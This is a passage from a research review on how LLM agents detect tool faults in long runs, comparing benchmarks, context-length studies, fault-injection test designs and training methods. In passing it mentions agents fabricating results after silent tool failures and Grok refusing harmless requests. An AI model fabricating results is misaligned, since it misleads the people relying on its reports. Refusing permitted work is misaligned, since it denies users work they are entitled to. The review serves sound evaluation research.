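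As with the code-tool faults described earlier, a model's activations can contain more information than its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of seven small open models as the models read each step. On the longer runs, the classifiers chose the right step 18 to 29% of the time, while the models' own answers were right at most 18% of the time. But because the classifiers learned from labeled examples, they may have learned regularities in the labels as well as real signs of error.

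Reading a run in pieces does not reliably help models find the error. The original Who&When paper found that models located the faulty step better when they judged the log step by step than when they read it all at once, and attributed this to the difficulty of finding information in long contexts. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, six of the seven small models did better on short runs when they read everything at once. On the longer runs, three did better step by step and one did worse, but the differences were only one or two runs.

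A diagnosis can be useful even if it often names the wrong step. Qi and colleagues had GLM-5.1 retry tasks it had failed, with feedback from TrajDebug in its instructions. Overall success across three sets of tasks rose from 78% to 89%. Feedback from a simpler method, in which a model reflected on the failed run, raised it to 85%. The researchers don't report how often a second attempt succeeded without feedback, so part of each gain may come from trying again.

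### Accuracy by the position of the faulty step

Measuring the effect of position would require comparing early and late errors in runs with similar lengths and numbers of errors. TrajDebug and AgentProcessBench report where errors occur but break down accuracy by run length rather than by error position.

Their datasets allow only a loose comparison of early and late errors. In τ²-bench runs, errors tend to come in the middle or later, while in AgentProcessBench many of the first errors in GAIA runs occur at step 1. Qi and colleagues' models did much better on τ²-bench than on GAIA, which could mean that late errors are easier to find, but the best model in AgentProcessBench identified the first error about equally often in both, at 64% and 65%. The two datasets also differ in their tasks and tools, so neither result is strong evidence about the effect of position.

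Labels can create a false effect of position. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports results for a rule that always named the last step as the point of failure, without reading the run. The rule was right 67 to 96% of the time on three sets of customer-service failures. In most of these failures the agent had given up, and the benchmark labels the step where it did so.

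Naagarajan and Streif replayed failed runs on a fresh database to check how often a failure had a decisive step, meaning the first action after which the correct actions could no longer reach the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had one. For these, the labels were closer to the middle of the run, and the rule did little better than chance.

A judge can therefore score badly simply because it defines the error differently. On two sets of airline runs, a Mistral model named the labeled step 41% and 5% of the time. When its instructions explained that giving up counted as the decisive step, its scores rose to 85% and 31%. Someone studying these runs could easily conclude that models are better at finding late errors, even though the models have only learned which step the labels favor.

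The problem is smaller in Who&When, where the labeled steps are more spread out. Always naming the last step is right for 12% of the hand-crafted runs, and always naming the first is right for 16% of the automatically generated ones. In Qi and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 12% on the hand-crafted runs, so reading the log gave it no better result than always naming the last step.

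Xu and Gao's text-game runs would allow a better comparison if the models' answers were grouped by the step containing the error, because every run has the same number of steps and one inserted error. The errors would first need to be reworded so that a model can find them only by using the earlier text.

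## Whether context length or task progress causes late failures

In the RITE workflows, agents noticed late wrong values less often than early ones. When a wrong value appears late, the context is longer, but the agent has also had more time to make its own mistakes and has fewer steps left for repairs.

Suppose the agent from the earlier example may make at most 60 tool calls, and that working around a dead server takes 8 of them. The server might die at call 10 or at call 55:

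| | Fault at call 10 | Fault at call 55 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context length at the decision step | 19,000 tokens | 86,500 tokens |
| Earlier calls in which the agent may have made mistakes | 9 | 54 |
| Calls left for repair | 50 | 5 |

The agent can't recover from the second fault even if it notices the fault immediately. A benchmark that scores only task success would count this as a late failure, however well the model handles long contexts.

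Late failures in ordinary runs are also hard to interpret because harder tasks take longer. *Rufus-Air* (2026) reports that a search agent on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-search questions, was right 88% of the time when it finished within 25 iterations, 64% when it took 25 to 50, and less than 30% when it took longer.

### Compounding and inherited mistakes

Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a measure of whether an agent fails at a long task more often than the compounding of ordinary errors would predict:

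Γ = ln(expected success / observed success)

where the expected success comes from running the same agent on each stage separately. If an agent succeeds at each of four independent repairs 80% of the time, the expected success is 0.8⁴ ≈ 41%. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, Γ is ln(0.41 / 0.10) ≈ 1.41. A positive value means that the full run went worse than the separate stages predict, but it doesn't identify the cause.

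An agent may fail late in a task because of its own earlier work. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct version of the code, and 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. The bugs and their order were the same, so neither harder bugs nor a later place in the series explains the difference. Likewise, an agent that gets a tool error at call 55 may fail because of something it broke at call 20.

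### Mittal's three regimes

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effects of step count and context length, using 10,664 trajectories from nine models. The models, all now old, include open models with 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, as well as GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Three of the four tasks deliver a stream of operations. The model keeps track of account balances, follows one variable through a series of assignments, or applies a series of edits to a short string. The horizon is the number of operations, from 2 to 32. Mittal presented the same operations in three ways, called regimes, and measured how fast success fell. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success each time the horizon doubles:

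| Regime | How the operations arrive | Slope | Odds of success are multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural | One per turn, with the full history | −0.44 | 0.64 |
| Compressed | One per turn, with a carried-over state and only recent history | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| Padded | All in a single turn | −0.40 | 0.67 |

For example, a model that succeeds 80% of the time with 2 operations would succeed with 32 operations about 41% of the time at the natural slope, 20% at the compressed slope and 45% at the padded slope. In the actual data, the padded regime started from a lower success rate, and the natural regime did best at every horizon.

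Mittal concludes that step count, not context length, drives the decline. Shortening the contexts made the decline steeper (*p* = 3 × 10⁻⁶), when it should have made it gentler if long contexts were the problem. The padded slope did not differ significantly from the natural one (*p* = 0.51), so spreading the operations over many turns doesn't seem to be the cause either.

### Problems with the step-count conclusion

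The compressed regime shortens the context by removing part of the agent's record of its own work. If the carried-over state lists a balance as 340 when it should be 430, a model with the full history could correct the figure from the deposits, but the compressed history may no longer include them. The steeper slope therefore combines any benefit of a shorter context with the harm from lost information, and the harm could be larger. Mittal notes that this regime removes the "scaffold" of the model's earlier reasoning, but still treats the result as evidence against an effect of length.

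Yang and colleagues also point out that losing history changes the task on later turns for the terminal agent whose summaries failed. An agent without a record of which files it has edited has a harder task than one with that record, even though its context is shorter.

The padded regime puts all the operations into one turn and, despite its name, adds no irrelevant text, so it tests the effect of turns, not of length. The contexts were probably short in every regime, since 32 brief operations and replies would fill only a few thousand tokens. The study also can't rule out that models use information in the middle of a context less well, because no regime moves the same text to different depths.

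Mittal's data also suggest that steps are not equally hard throughout a run. In long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third. Some of this drop may come from counting the same error repeatedly, because models rarely recovered after their first mistake and a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too. Sinha and colleagues scored their running-total task in a way that avoided this problem.

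The fourth task uses real tool calls but was not included in the comparison of regimes. The agent has to follow a hidden chain of nodes, inspecting each one to find the next. Seven of the nine models always succeeded with 2 steps, and none succeeded more than 33% of the time with 16. Context length and step count increased together in this task. The results are also noisy, as Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 7% of the time with 4 steps and 33% with 16.

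### When a shorter history helps

Removing history can have the opposite effect if the agent can still look up the current state. Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026), in *Less Context, Better Agents*, had GPT-5 enter 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software. The agent had to split each bill into separate items until the unallocated amount was exactly zero. The averages over five runs were:

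| History | Bills completed |
| --- | --- |
| Full | 71.0% |
| Last five tool calls and results | 79.0% |
| Last five, plus a summary of some older ones | 91.6% |

After each action, the software returned the current state of the form, so the agent didn't need old tool results to track it. Mittal's models, however, had to rely on the conversation for the current balance. This could explain why a shorter history helped in one study and hurt in the other.

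However, the hotel experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. The old results were outdated versions of the same form, so removing them also removed text that competed with the current values. Liu found that such competing text can do far more harm than length does.

Results from search agents suggest that step count doesn't fully explain late failures. When Xia and colleagues kept only the tool results from the last three turns, Qwen3.5-397B made 40.5 tool calls per BrowseComp question instead of 21.7, yet its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 43.8%. If extra steps alone lowered accuracy, it should have fallen. This result may not apply to Mittal's tasks, however, because an extra search gives the agent another chance to find the answer, whereas an extra operation in those tasks only adds a chance to fail.

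Running out of steps wasn't the main problem for these agents either. With its full history, Qwen3.5-397B never ran out of turns or context on BrowseComp, but in 53.4% of runs it gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer. Prompting it to keep searching, up to twice per run, reduced that share only to 53.0%.

Xia and colleagues also compared runs by length and by "struggle", the share of steps that another model flagged for repeated failures or lack of progress. For GLM-4.7 on a related benchmark, runs with more struggle generally ended in these two ways more often than other runs of similar length. Longer runs also did so more often than shorter runs with similar struggle. This suggests that both the length and the content of the history affect how a run ends, although hard questions could increase length, struggle and the frequency of these endings.

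A cleaner way to shorten the context would keep the agent's record of its own work. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) replaces old tool results with a fixed placeholder but keeps the agent's reasoning, its actions and any tool-call errors. If Mittal's regimes used this method, a model would still see its earlier answers and any explicit errors, but it would lose old results that contained silent faults.

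Simply comparing runs with and without compaction is much less informative. In one set of very long software tasks that Peng and colleagues discuss, none of the 71 runs with compaction passed, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compaction may have caused failures, but it happens mainly in runs that have become long because the agent is struggling.

### ProgramDistill

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides data on much newer models. A coding agent gets a working web application whose code it can't read, and a copy with some features removed. It has to restore the missing features by trying out the working version and editing the copy. The restoration depth is the number of removed features in a chain where later features depend on earlier ones. In a project-planning application, for example, a user has to create a board before adding a card to it. At depth 8, the agent succeeds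 only if the whole chain works.

Nine models attempted 300 tasks. From depth 1 to depth 8, the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens per step, and the average success rate fell from 83.4% to 23.1%. Most of the growth in prompt size came by depth 4, but success continued to fall after that. Kim and colleagues also grouped runs by average prompt size. These are the success rates at five of the eight depths:

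| Average prompt size (tokens) | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000–80,000 | 82.6% | 77.1% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 24.2% |
| 80,000–120,000 | 77.0% | 58.9% | 39.5% | 30.1% | 22.5% |
| 120,000–200,000 | 54.5% | 68.8% | 33.3% | 25.4% | 23.1% |

Success fell with depth in every row, so longer contexts can't fully explain the decline. But at most depths, success was also lower in runs with longer prompts. The length itself could have caused this, or harder tasks could have led agents to read and try more.

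Comparing runs of the same task helps separate these possibilities. Kim and colleagues found that, within a task, longer prompts went with slightly higher success (a correlation of +0.11), which suggests that task difficulty explains at least part of the pattern. However, the comparison mixes nine models, and a strong model that checks its work thoroughly may have both longer prompts and more success. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, also spent the most steps inspecting the two applications. The average could therefore mask a small harmful effect of length.

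How much of the decline is just compounding? Kim and colleagues don't calculate this, but their scores allow a rough estimate. If features succeed independently at the depth-1 rate, the expected success at depth 8 is that rate to the eighth power:

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 8, expected | Depth 8, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 72% | 32% |
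| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 51% | 32% |
| Average of all nine | 83.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% |

The almost perfect match in the last row is misleading because raising an average to the eighth power gives too low a figure when models differ this much. The three strongest models all did worse than compounding predicts, so depth may itself add some difficulty.

Even this is uncertain, because only 50 tasks were at depth 1 and 25 at depth 8, and raising the single-feature success rate to the eighth power magnifies small errors in it. If Astra's true success rate on single features were 95%, its expected success rate at depth 8 would be 66%, close to what it achieved. The individual features in the deep tasks may also be harder.

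Agents checked less per feature as the tasks grew. Between depth 1 and depth 8, the average number of total steps only doubled, from 124 to 251, while steps spent inspecting the working application fell from 34.6 to 8.5 per feature. An agent that inspects less has fewer chances to notice an error, whatever its context length. The study doesn't establish why the agents inspected less.

### Adding filler to an agent's context

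Filler can lengthen the context without giving the agent more work to do. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmless tasks with simulated tools, step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They put up to 200,000 random tokens between the task description and the agent's first action. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero, with a sharp drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, although its context window is 2 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's score fell by only 10 points. The paper also lists 200,000 tokens as the longest filler for DeepSeek-V3.1, but that model's listed context window is 128,000 tokens, so it probably received less.

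Task progress can't explain the drop, because the tasks required the same steps with and without filler and the agents hadn't yet made any mistakes. Distance from the instructions might explain it, because the filler pushed them far from the end of the context. The filler was also random tokens, which are unlike anything in an ordinary tool history. Grok's score may partly reflect refusals, since Grok sometimes refuses harmless requests.

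In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split web tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then finding restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated web tasks until the context reached a chosen length. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate on the second part fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and o4-mini's fell from 46.2% to 21.2%.

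In this design, the new instruction stays close to the end, but the information it refers to is far back, as an old error would be. Some of the drop is unrelated to length, however, because runs with filler started with the browser on the last page of the last unrelated task, and the agent first had to navigate back to the right website. GPT-4.1 failed to do so in 72% of runs, averaged over context lengths. Agents that didn't return mostly continued the last unrelated task, which suggests that the filler distracted them from the real request. In Context Rot Evaluation, by contrast, unrelated prose barely hurt most models' performance.

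More realistic filler usually also gives the agent more work. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept the task instructions the same but put more data into the e-mail accounts, spreadsheets and databases that the agent had to search. As the data grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 72.0% to 21.3%.

At first, agents also made more tool calls as the data grew. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of calls levelled off for most models, but GPT-5.2's success still fell from 44.0% to 21.3%. An increase in steps can't easily explain this later decline. As in ProgramDistill, though, the agents didn't increase their checks in proportion to the work, so they may have failed because they left relevant data unread.

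### Which explanations the designs exclude

No single design separates all the explanations, but each excludes something as the only cause of the decline it measured:

| Design | Excluded as the only cause | Still possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mittal: all operations in one turn | Spreading the work over many turns | Number of operations, context length |
| Mittal: compressed history | Growth of the visible history | Number of operations, loss of needed information |
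| Kim and colleagues: runs with similar prompt sizes | Context length | Compounding, harder combinations, less checking |
| Hadeliya and colleagues: filler after the task | More required steps, earlier mistakes | Length, distance from the instructions, unusual text |
| Chung and colleagues: filler between two parts | More required work in the second part | Length, competing tasks, different starting page |
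| Sinha and colleagues: correct or wrong answers in the history, always at turn 100 | Context length, number of turns | Influence of earlier mistakes |

The results are compatible if length and task progress both matter. ProgramDistill is evidence that long tasks are harder even at similar context lengths, and the filler experiments are evidence that a longer context can hurt even when the work stays the same. The size of the length effect in current models is uncertain because the filler experiments used models from 2025, and those models differed widely.

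These studies measured task success, not whether agents noticed a tool fault. To show that context length causes agents to miss late faults, researchers would have to vary the amount of earlier text while keeping the fault, the task step at which it appears, and the number of steps left the same.

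## Injecting faults at chosen context depths in tests and training

An experimenter can vary an error's position in the context without changing its position in the task by saving a run just before a tool call and continuing several copies of it. The copies have the same history, including any earlier mistakes, and the same work left. The harness returns the same faulty result in each copy but puts different amounts of filler before and after it. If agents notice the fault less often with one arrangement of filler than with another, the cause is the placement of the text or chance.

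### Saving a run and placing the fault

The saved copy has to include the environment as well as the context, because an agent that continues from it will read files and query databases again. A layer between the agent and its tools can inject the fault. The layer described in *AgentCheck* (2026) records every tool call and can change the response before the agent receives it. Before collecting data, Kraishan tested a similar layer on every task to check that each fault fired exactly once and that corrupting a value kept its type and left the environment unchanged.

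Saving the run at the call also guarantees that the fault occurs, whereas two of the faults in Kraishan's trials occurred only 71% and 74% of the time.

Other tests place faults by step rather than by context depth. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) always corrupts the first tool call, for example by changing London to Manchester after the model has written the call. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives each eligible step a fixed chance of a fault and uses the same random seeds for every method it compares. If that chance is 10%, a 5-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault and a 20-step task has an 88% chance, so longer tasks have more faults as well as longer contexts.

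Filler before the fault lengthens the context but leaves the fault near the end, while filler between the fault and the agent's decision also moves the fault away from the end. To separate the effect of distance from that of length, every copy of a task should contain the same filler and differ only in where the fault appears.

The model normally responds as soon as it gets a result, so a test needs a way to put text between the fault and the model's next decision. One solution is to have the saved turn make several calls at once, such as the call under test and a few file reads. The harness then returns all the results together, with the faulty one first, in the middle or last. The model didn't choose these file reads, but they are the same in every copy.

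The experimenter could instead write several more turns after the fault. The history would then show the agent continuing as if nothing were wrong, and the model might imitate that. Such a test measures whether agents return to an error they have already passed over, which is a different question.

### A design with 18 cells

Take the earlier agent with 4,000 tokens of instructions and 1,500 tokens per call, and save the same runs before call 10 and before call 40. Using the same runs matters because tasks that last 40 calls may be harder than tasks that end sooner. Filler brings every context to 124,000 tokens at the decision step:

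| Place of the faulty result | Distance from the end | Relative depth | Filler before it, call 10 | Filler before it, call 40 | Filler after it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | 1,500 | 0.99 | 105,000 | 60,000 | 0 |
| Middle | 31,500 | 0.75 | 75,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| First | 61,500 | 0.50 | 45,000 | 0 | 60,000 |

At each combination of step and distance, some runs get an explicit error, some get a silent fault and some get a correct result. With two steps and three distances, this makes 18 cells.

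The tool counts records, as in the earlier database example, and its correct result is two counts, 340 and 610, and their total, 950. The explicit error is a timeout, and the silent fault changes the total to 1,000. The counts that contradict the wrong total are in the same result, so they move with the fault. If the evidence were in an older message, moving the fault away from the end of the context would also bring it closer to that evidence, and the effects of the two changes could cancel out.

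*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a fault of this kind in flight reservations. It moves the return date earlier but leaves the outbound flight unchanged, so an agent can detect the fault from the order of the dates.

### Recording what the harness cuts

Added filler can trigger the harness's limits. Under Codex's example limit of 12,000 tokens per result, the 60,000 tokens of file reads would have to be split across at least five results, and compaction could still remove the fault before the model received it. If compaction removed the fault more often when it was further back, that would look like position bias.

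The experimenter needs to save both the full tool result and the exact text of each request to the model. Searching the saved request shows whether it contained the fault, and counting tokens gives the fault's actual distance from the end. The experimenter can report runs in which the harness removed the fault separately, as a harness effect. For silent faults, the experimenter also needs to check that the request contained the evidence needed to recognize the value as wrong.

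### Three kinds of filler

The choice of filler can create a position effect or hide one. In Context Rot Evaluation, testing MiMo-v2-Flash at 64,000 tokens would have led to opposite conclusions depending on whether the filler was worked solutions or unrelated prose.

Padding the context with neutral prose, such as encyclopedia articles, comes closest to testing distance alone because the prose contains no competing errors. But a timeout message stands out more among articles than among tool results, so these tests may understate how often agents miss errors in practice. Agents may also remark that a file read has returned an irrelevant article, and a careless judge would count that as noticing the injected fault.

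Real tool output looks like an agent's normal history. One way to produce it is to put more data into the environment while keeping the meaning of the task fixed, as Zeng and colleagues do in LOCA-bench. But real output can include real errors, which agents may report instead of the injected one. It can also contain information that helps with the task or reveals that the injected value is wrong. The experimenter should search it for error messages and any mention of the altered record.

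**Logs with harmless warnings** imitate a crowded history. If agents miss more faults in these logs than in prose, it is likely because similar text interferes and the agents have learned that they can ignore warnings. Every copy should therefore contain the same warnings. The judge also has to check whether the agent identified the injected fault, because a comment about a harmless warning isn't a detection.

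The design is worth running with all three. A drop with distance in all of them would suggest that distance itself matters, while a drop only among the warnings would suggest that agents can use distant text but have trouble picking out the right item when it is far back.

Fillers may also cause different mistakes in different models. When Zhang and colleagues placed problems in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions, 98% of the wrong answers from Qwen 2.5-7B and MiMo-v2-Flash matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 55% for GLM-4.7-FlashX. Reading a sample of the missed faults would help distinguish confusion with similar text from other failures.

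### The position effect

For one kind of fault at one task step, the position effect is:

position effect = share of runs that notice the fault at 1,500 tokens from the end − share that notice it at 61,500

If 90% of agents notice the timeout at the short distance and 80% at the long one, the effect of distance is 10 percentage points. The result at the middle distance shows whether the decline is gradual.

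Interpreting this number requires the no-fault runs. Suppose agents report a problem in 25% of those runs when the correct result comes last and in 15% when it comes first. The sensitivity measure d′ is then 1.96 at the short distance and 1.88 at the long one. Agents would be nearly as good at telling faulty results from sound ones at the long distance as at the short one, and most of the 10-point drop would come from their reporting fewer problems whether or not the result was faulty.

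Comparing call 10 with call 40 at the same distance estimates the effect of task progress. This comparison is more confounded, because at call 10 more of the context is filler rather than the agent's own work.

### How many runs the design needs

For two cells with independent runs, the usual approximation for the number of runs per cell is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

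Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two noticing rates, 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 90% to 80%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196

About 200 runs per cell are enough for this comparison, or 3,600 for all 18 cells with one kind of filler. Other comparisons need more:

| Fall in noticing | Runs per cell |
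| --- | --- |
| 90% to 80% | about 200 |
| 90% to 85% | about 680 |
| 60% to 50% | about 385 |

The last row applies to silent faults, since agents in Kraishan's study noticed 58.8% of corrupted values. By comparison, Context Rot Evaluation used 50 problems per condition, so a single score has a margin of error of up to 14 points.

These figures assume independent runs, but repeated runs of one task tend to have similar results. If each cell has its own tasks, with *m* runs per task, the required number of runs is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between results from the same task. With 10 runs per task and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 200 runs become 560.

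Kraishan's data suggest that trials of the same task can be highly correlated. The 374 trials with corrupted values came from 24 tasks, and the 95% interval for the noticing rate, adjusted for trials that share a task, was 46 to 71%. Independent trials would have given about 54 to 64%. By this rough calculation, the 374 trials were only as informative about the overall rate as 57 independent ones. More runs of the same 24 tasks would have narrowed the interval only slightly.

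Continuing the same saved runs in every cell reduces this problem, because a task that makes faults easy to notice raises the rate at both distances. Differences between tasks in the position effect itself still matter, and only a pilot study can show how large they are. The analysis should compare distances within each task and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, as Kraishan did. Repeated runs also need some randomness in the model's output, since a model that always chooses the most likely token would produce the same output each time.

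### After the first decision

Checking whether an agent notices the error at the decision step takes only one model response per run. To measure recovery, the experimenter has to let the agents continue and give them the same number of remaining calls at both task steps.

The copies then diverge because each agent chooses what to read next. He and colleagues examined this in 1,191 runs with faults on retail and airline tasks. In one airline fault, a tool reports that it has changed a reservation when it has not. One agent may reread the reservation before telling the user that the change went through, another may reread it only afterwards, and a third may never reread it.

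In 44 runs, an agent relied on the false information and valid evidence against it appeared at some point. The evidence came before the agent first used the information in 17 runs and after in the other 27, so it would be wrong to count all 44 as cases of agents ignoring evidence. Researchers who continue a position experiment past the first decision should therefore record when such evidence enters the context, or they may wrongly attribute a missing check to the position of the fault.

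### Varying depth in training

The same setup could produce training episodes. For each episode, the environment would randomly choose a task step, a distance and a kind of result. If the fault were always in the newest result, the agent could learn to check only there. Without fault-free episodes, it could learn to report a problem every time.

The scoring also has to depend on the fault. A wrong value can leave the environment's final state unchanged, so the reward should also be based on whether the figures the agent reports to the user are correct.

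An agent can't learn to respond to a fault that the harness has cut from its context. If the error text is gone and nothing else in the context shows the failure, the agent's input is the same whether or not the tool failed, and so are the probabilities of its next actions. At most it can learn a general habit, such as making every call twice. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* similarly argues that agents that reflect on their own outputs have no error to reflect on when a result is silently truncated.

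Yang and colleagues drew the same lesson from the failed summaries in their terminal-agent training. Optimizing the actions afterwards doesn't restore the history that was missing when the agent chose them, and the agent may learn to cope with a loss the harness could have avoided. The trainer also has to use the text the model received. If it used a full log in place of a truncated one, it would treat the agent as having ignored an error that was never in its context.

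The way a training system collects runs can also exclude those with deep faults. To save time, Yang and colleagues started 560 runs per batch, kept the first 512 to finish and cancelled the rest. They warn that this favors faster tasks. If runs with deep faults take longer, because their contexts are longer or the agent does more checking, the rule would remove many of them from the training data.

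### How reward reaches a late correction

In T1, the terminal agent that Yang and colleagues trained, the reward arrives once, at the end of a run. It is the number of tests passed divided by 20. A second network, the critic, predicts this final score from the context so far. With their settings, the credit for an action is:

credit = final score − critic's prediction just before the action

Suppose a wrong value at call 20 will make six of ten tests fail unless the agent corrects it. The agent corrects it at call 50, passes all ten tests and scores 0.5. If the critic predicted 0.25 just before the correction and 0.45 just after, the correction gets 0.25 credit and the next action gets only 0.05.

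Earlier actions also get credit. If the prediction at call 45 was also 0.25, that call gets the same credit as the correction, even if it contributed nothing. This should average out over many runs, because similar calls also occur in runs where the agent never corrects the value and the final score is below the prediction.

The critic in T1 has the same architecture as the agent and processes the same context, so it may have the same position bias. If its prediction stays near 0.45 despite a fault in the middle of the context, the correction gets a credit of only about 0.05.

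Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative, has no critic. It runs each task several times and compares each run's score with the group average. Every token in a run then gets the same credit, including tokens from the steps where the agent overlooked the fault. If all runs in a group miss the fault and get the same score, the agent learns nothing from them.

Yang and colleagues tried GRPO with the same harness and reward, and the agent solved 51.7% of tasks on a terminal benchmark after both 10 and 20 training steps. With the critic, it solved 56.2% after 10 steps and 64.0% after 110. The gap at step 10 is only four of 89 tasks, and the agent wasn't trained specifically on tool faults in either run. For fault training, starting each group from a copy saved just after the fault would at least limit the comparison to how the agent responded to it.

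### PALADIN

In *PALADIN*, the most prominent experiment on training agents with injected tool faults, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) built more than 50,000 training examples from the tool-use dataset ToolBench. For most examples, they cut a recorded run at its first failure and had GPT-5 write a recovery, such as a retry, a different tool or an honest report that the task was impossible. About 80% of the examples contained failures, and the rest were clean runs.

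Recovery with Gemma-3-12B rose from 23.75% to 89.86% according to the abstract, or 89.68% according to the main results table. Training was only part of this gain. When a tool fails, the trained agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows the recovery action listed there. The researchers tested the agents with and without this lookup:

| Model | Untrained | Trained, no lookup | Trained, with lookup |
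| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.7% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8% | 48.6% | 79.8% |
| AM-Thinking-V1 | 49.9% | 81.2% | 96.1% |

For Gemma, training added about 38 points and the lookup another 28. A comparison agent without the recovery training reached 76.3% with a separate critic and a lookup that usually offered suitable recovery actions. Good advice at the time of the error may therefore help as much as training, which fits Woo and colleagues' finding that guidance next to an error helps.

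GPT-5 simulated the tools and also graded the runs, using guidelines that listed the expected recovery strategies. The scores may be lower with real tools, where a retry can fail for reasons the guidelines don't cover.

The experiment also provides little evidence about context position. Vuddanti and colleagues set the turn at which each fault occurred but not its distance from the end of the context. They trained with contexts of 8,192 tokens, which are too short to include an error 30,000 tokens back. The lookup also depends on a recognizable failure, so it is less useful for a plausible wrong number.

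### Training that evens out positions

Another line of work trains models to use text equally well wherever it appears. The method Pos2Distill, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias*, uses a model's performance in a good position to teach it in worse ones. The model first answers a question with the relevant document in first place among 20. The researchers then move the document and train the model to give that answer the same probabilities as before. For a document at position *i*, they minimize:

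KL( *P*₀(answer | document first) ‖ *P*(answer | document at *i*) )

KL measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, *P*₀ comes from the original model and *P* from the model in training. Positions with larger differences get more weight, and a further term preserves performance in first place. Accuracy on one question set changed as follows:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
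| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, before | 72.5% | 62.3% | 60.7% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| Mistral-7B, after | 70.5% | 70.7% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, before | 73.6% | 57.3% | 56.9% | 57.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5-7B, after | 69.9% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% |

Both models' scores became much more even across positions, but fell by 2 to 4 points at the first position. Training on the answers as plain text, without matching the probabilities, didn't raise Qwen's average. Mistral's gain carried over from 20 documents to 50 (about 8,000 tokens), where the gap between its best and worst positions fell from 17.8 to 3.0 points.

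A second version handles questions that need two documents, a task closer to recognizing a silent fault from older text. It trains the model on reasoning it produced when both documents were next to each other at the end. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between the best and worst arrangements fell from 11.6 to 4.8 points.

Applied to agents, the method would train the model to respond to a fault further back in the context as it does to one in the newest result. No experiment published in 2026 or earlier seems to train agents on tool faults at varied context depths. The nearest is *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which groups failed runs on math problems by whether the injected error came in the first, middle or final third. It uses these runs to test methods for locating errors. Later errors have a longer history before them.

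It is therefore a conjecture that position-balanced training would help agents notice distant faults. Even between question-answering tasks, the benefit only partly transferred. The single-document version of the training raised accuracy on a two-document task by 3.3 points, while the version designed for that task raised it by 7.1. In all of these tasks, the model is also told what to look for, which an agent usually isn't.

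The method also can't teach a model to handle errors better than it already does in the good position. Agents notice most explicit errors there, so they would have good responses to learn from. They would miss many silent faults even in that position, and training would copy those misses to the other distances. Recent models with little position bias would have less to gain with either kind of fault.

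Researchers could test the conjecture by training one agent on faults at varied distances and another on the same number of faults, all in the newest result. They would then compare how much a fault's position affects whether each agent notices it, using distances, tools and filler that were not in either agent's training.
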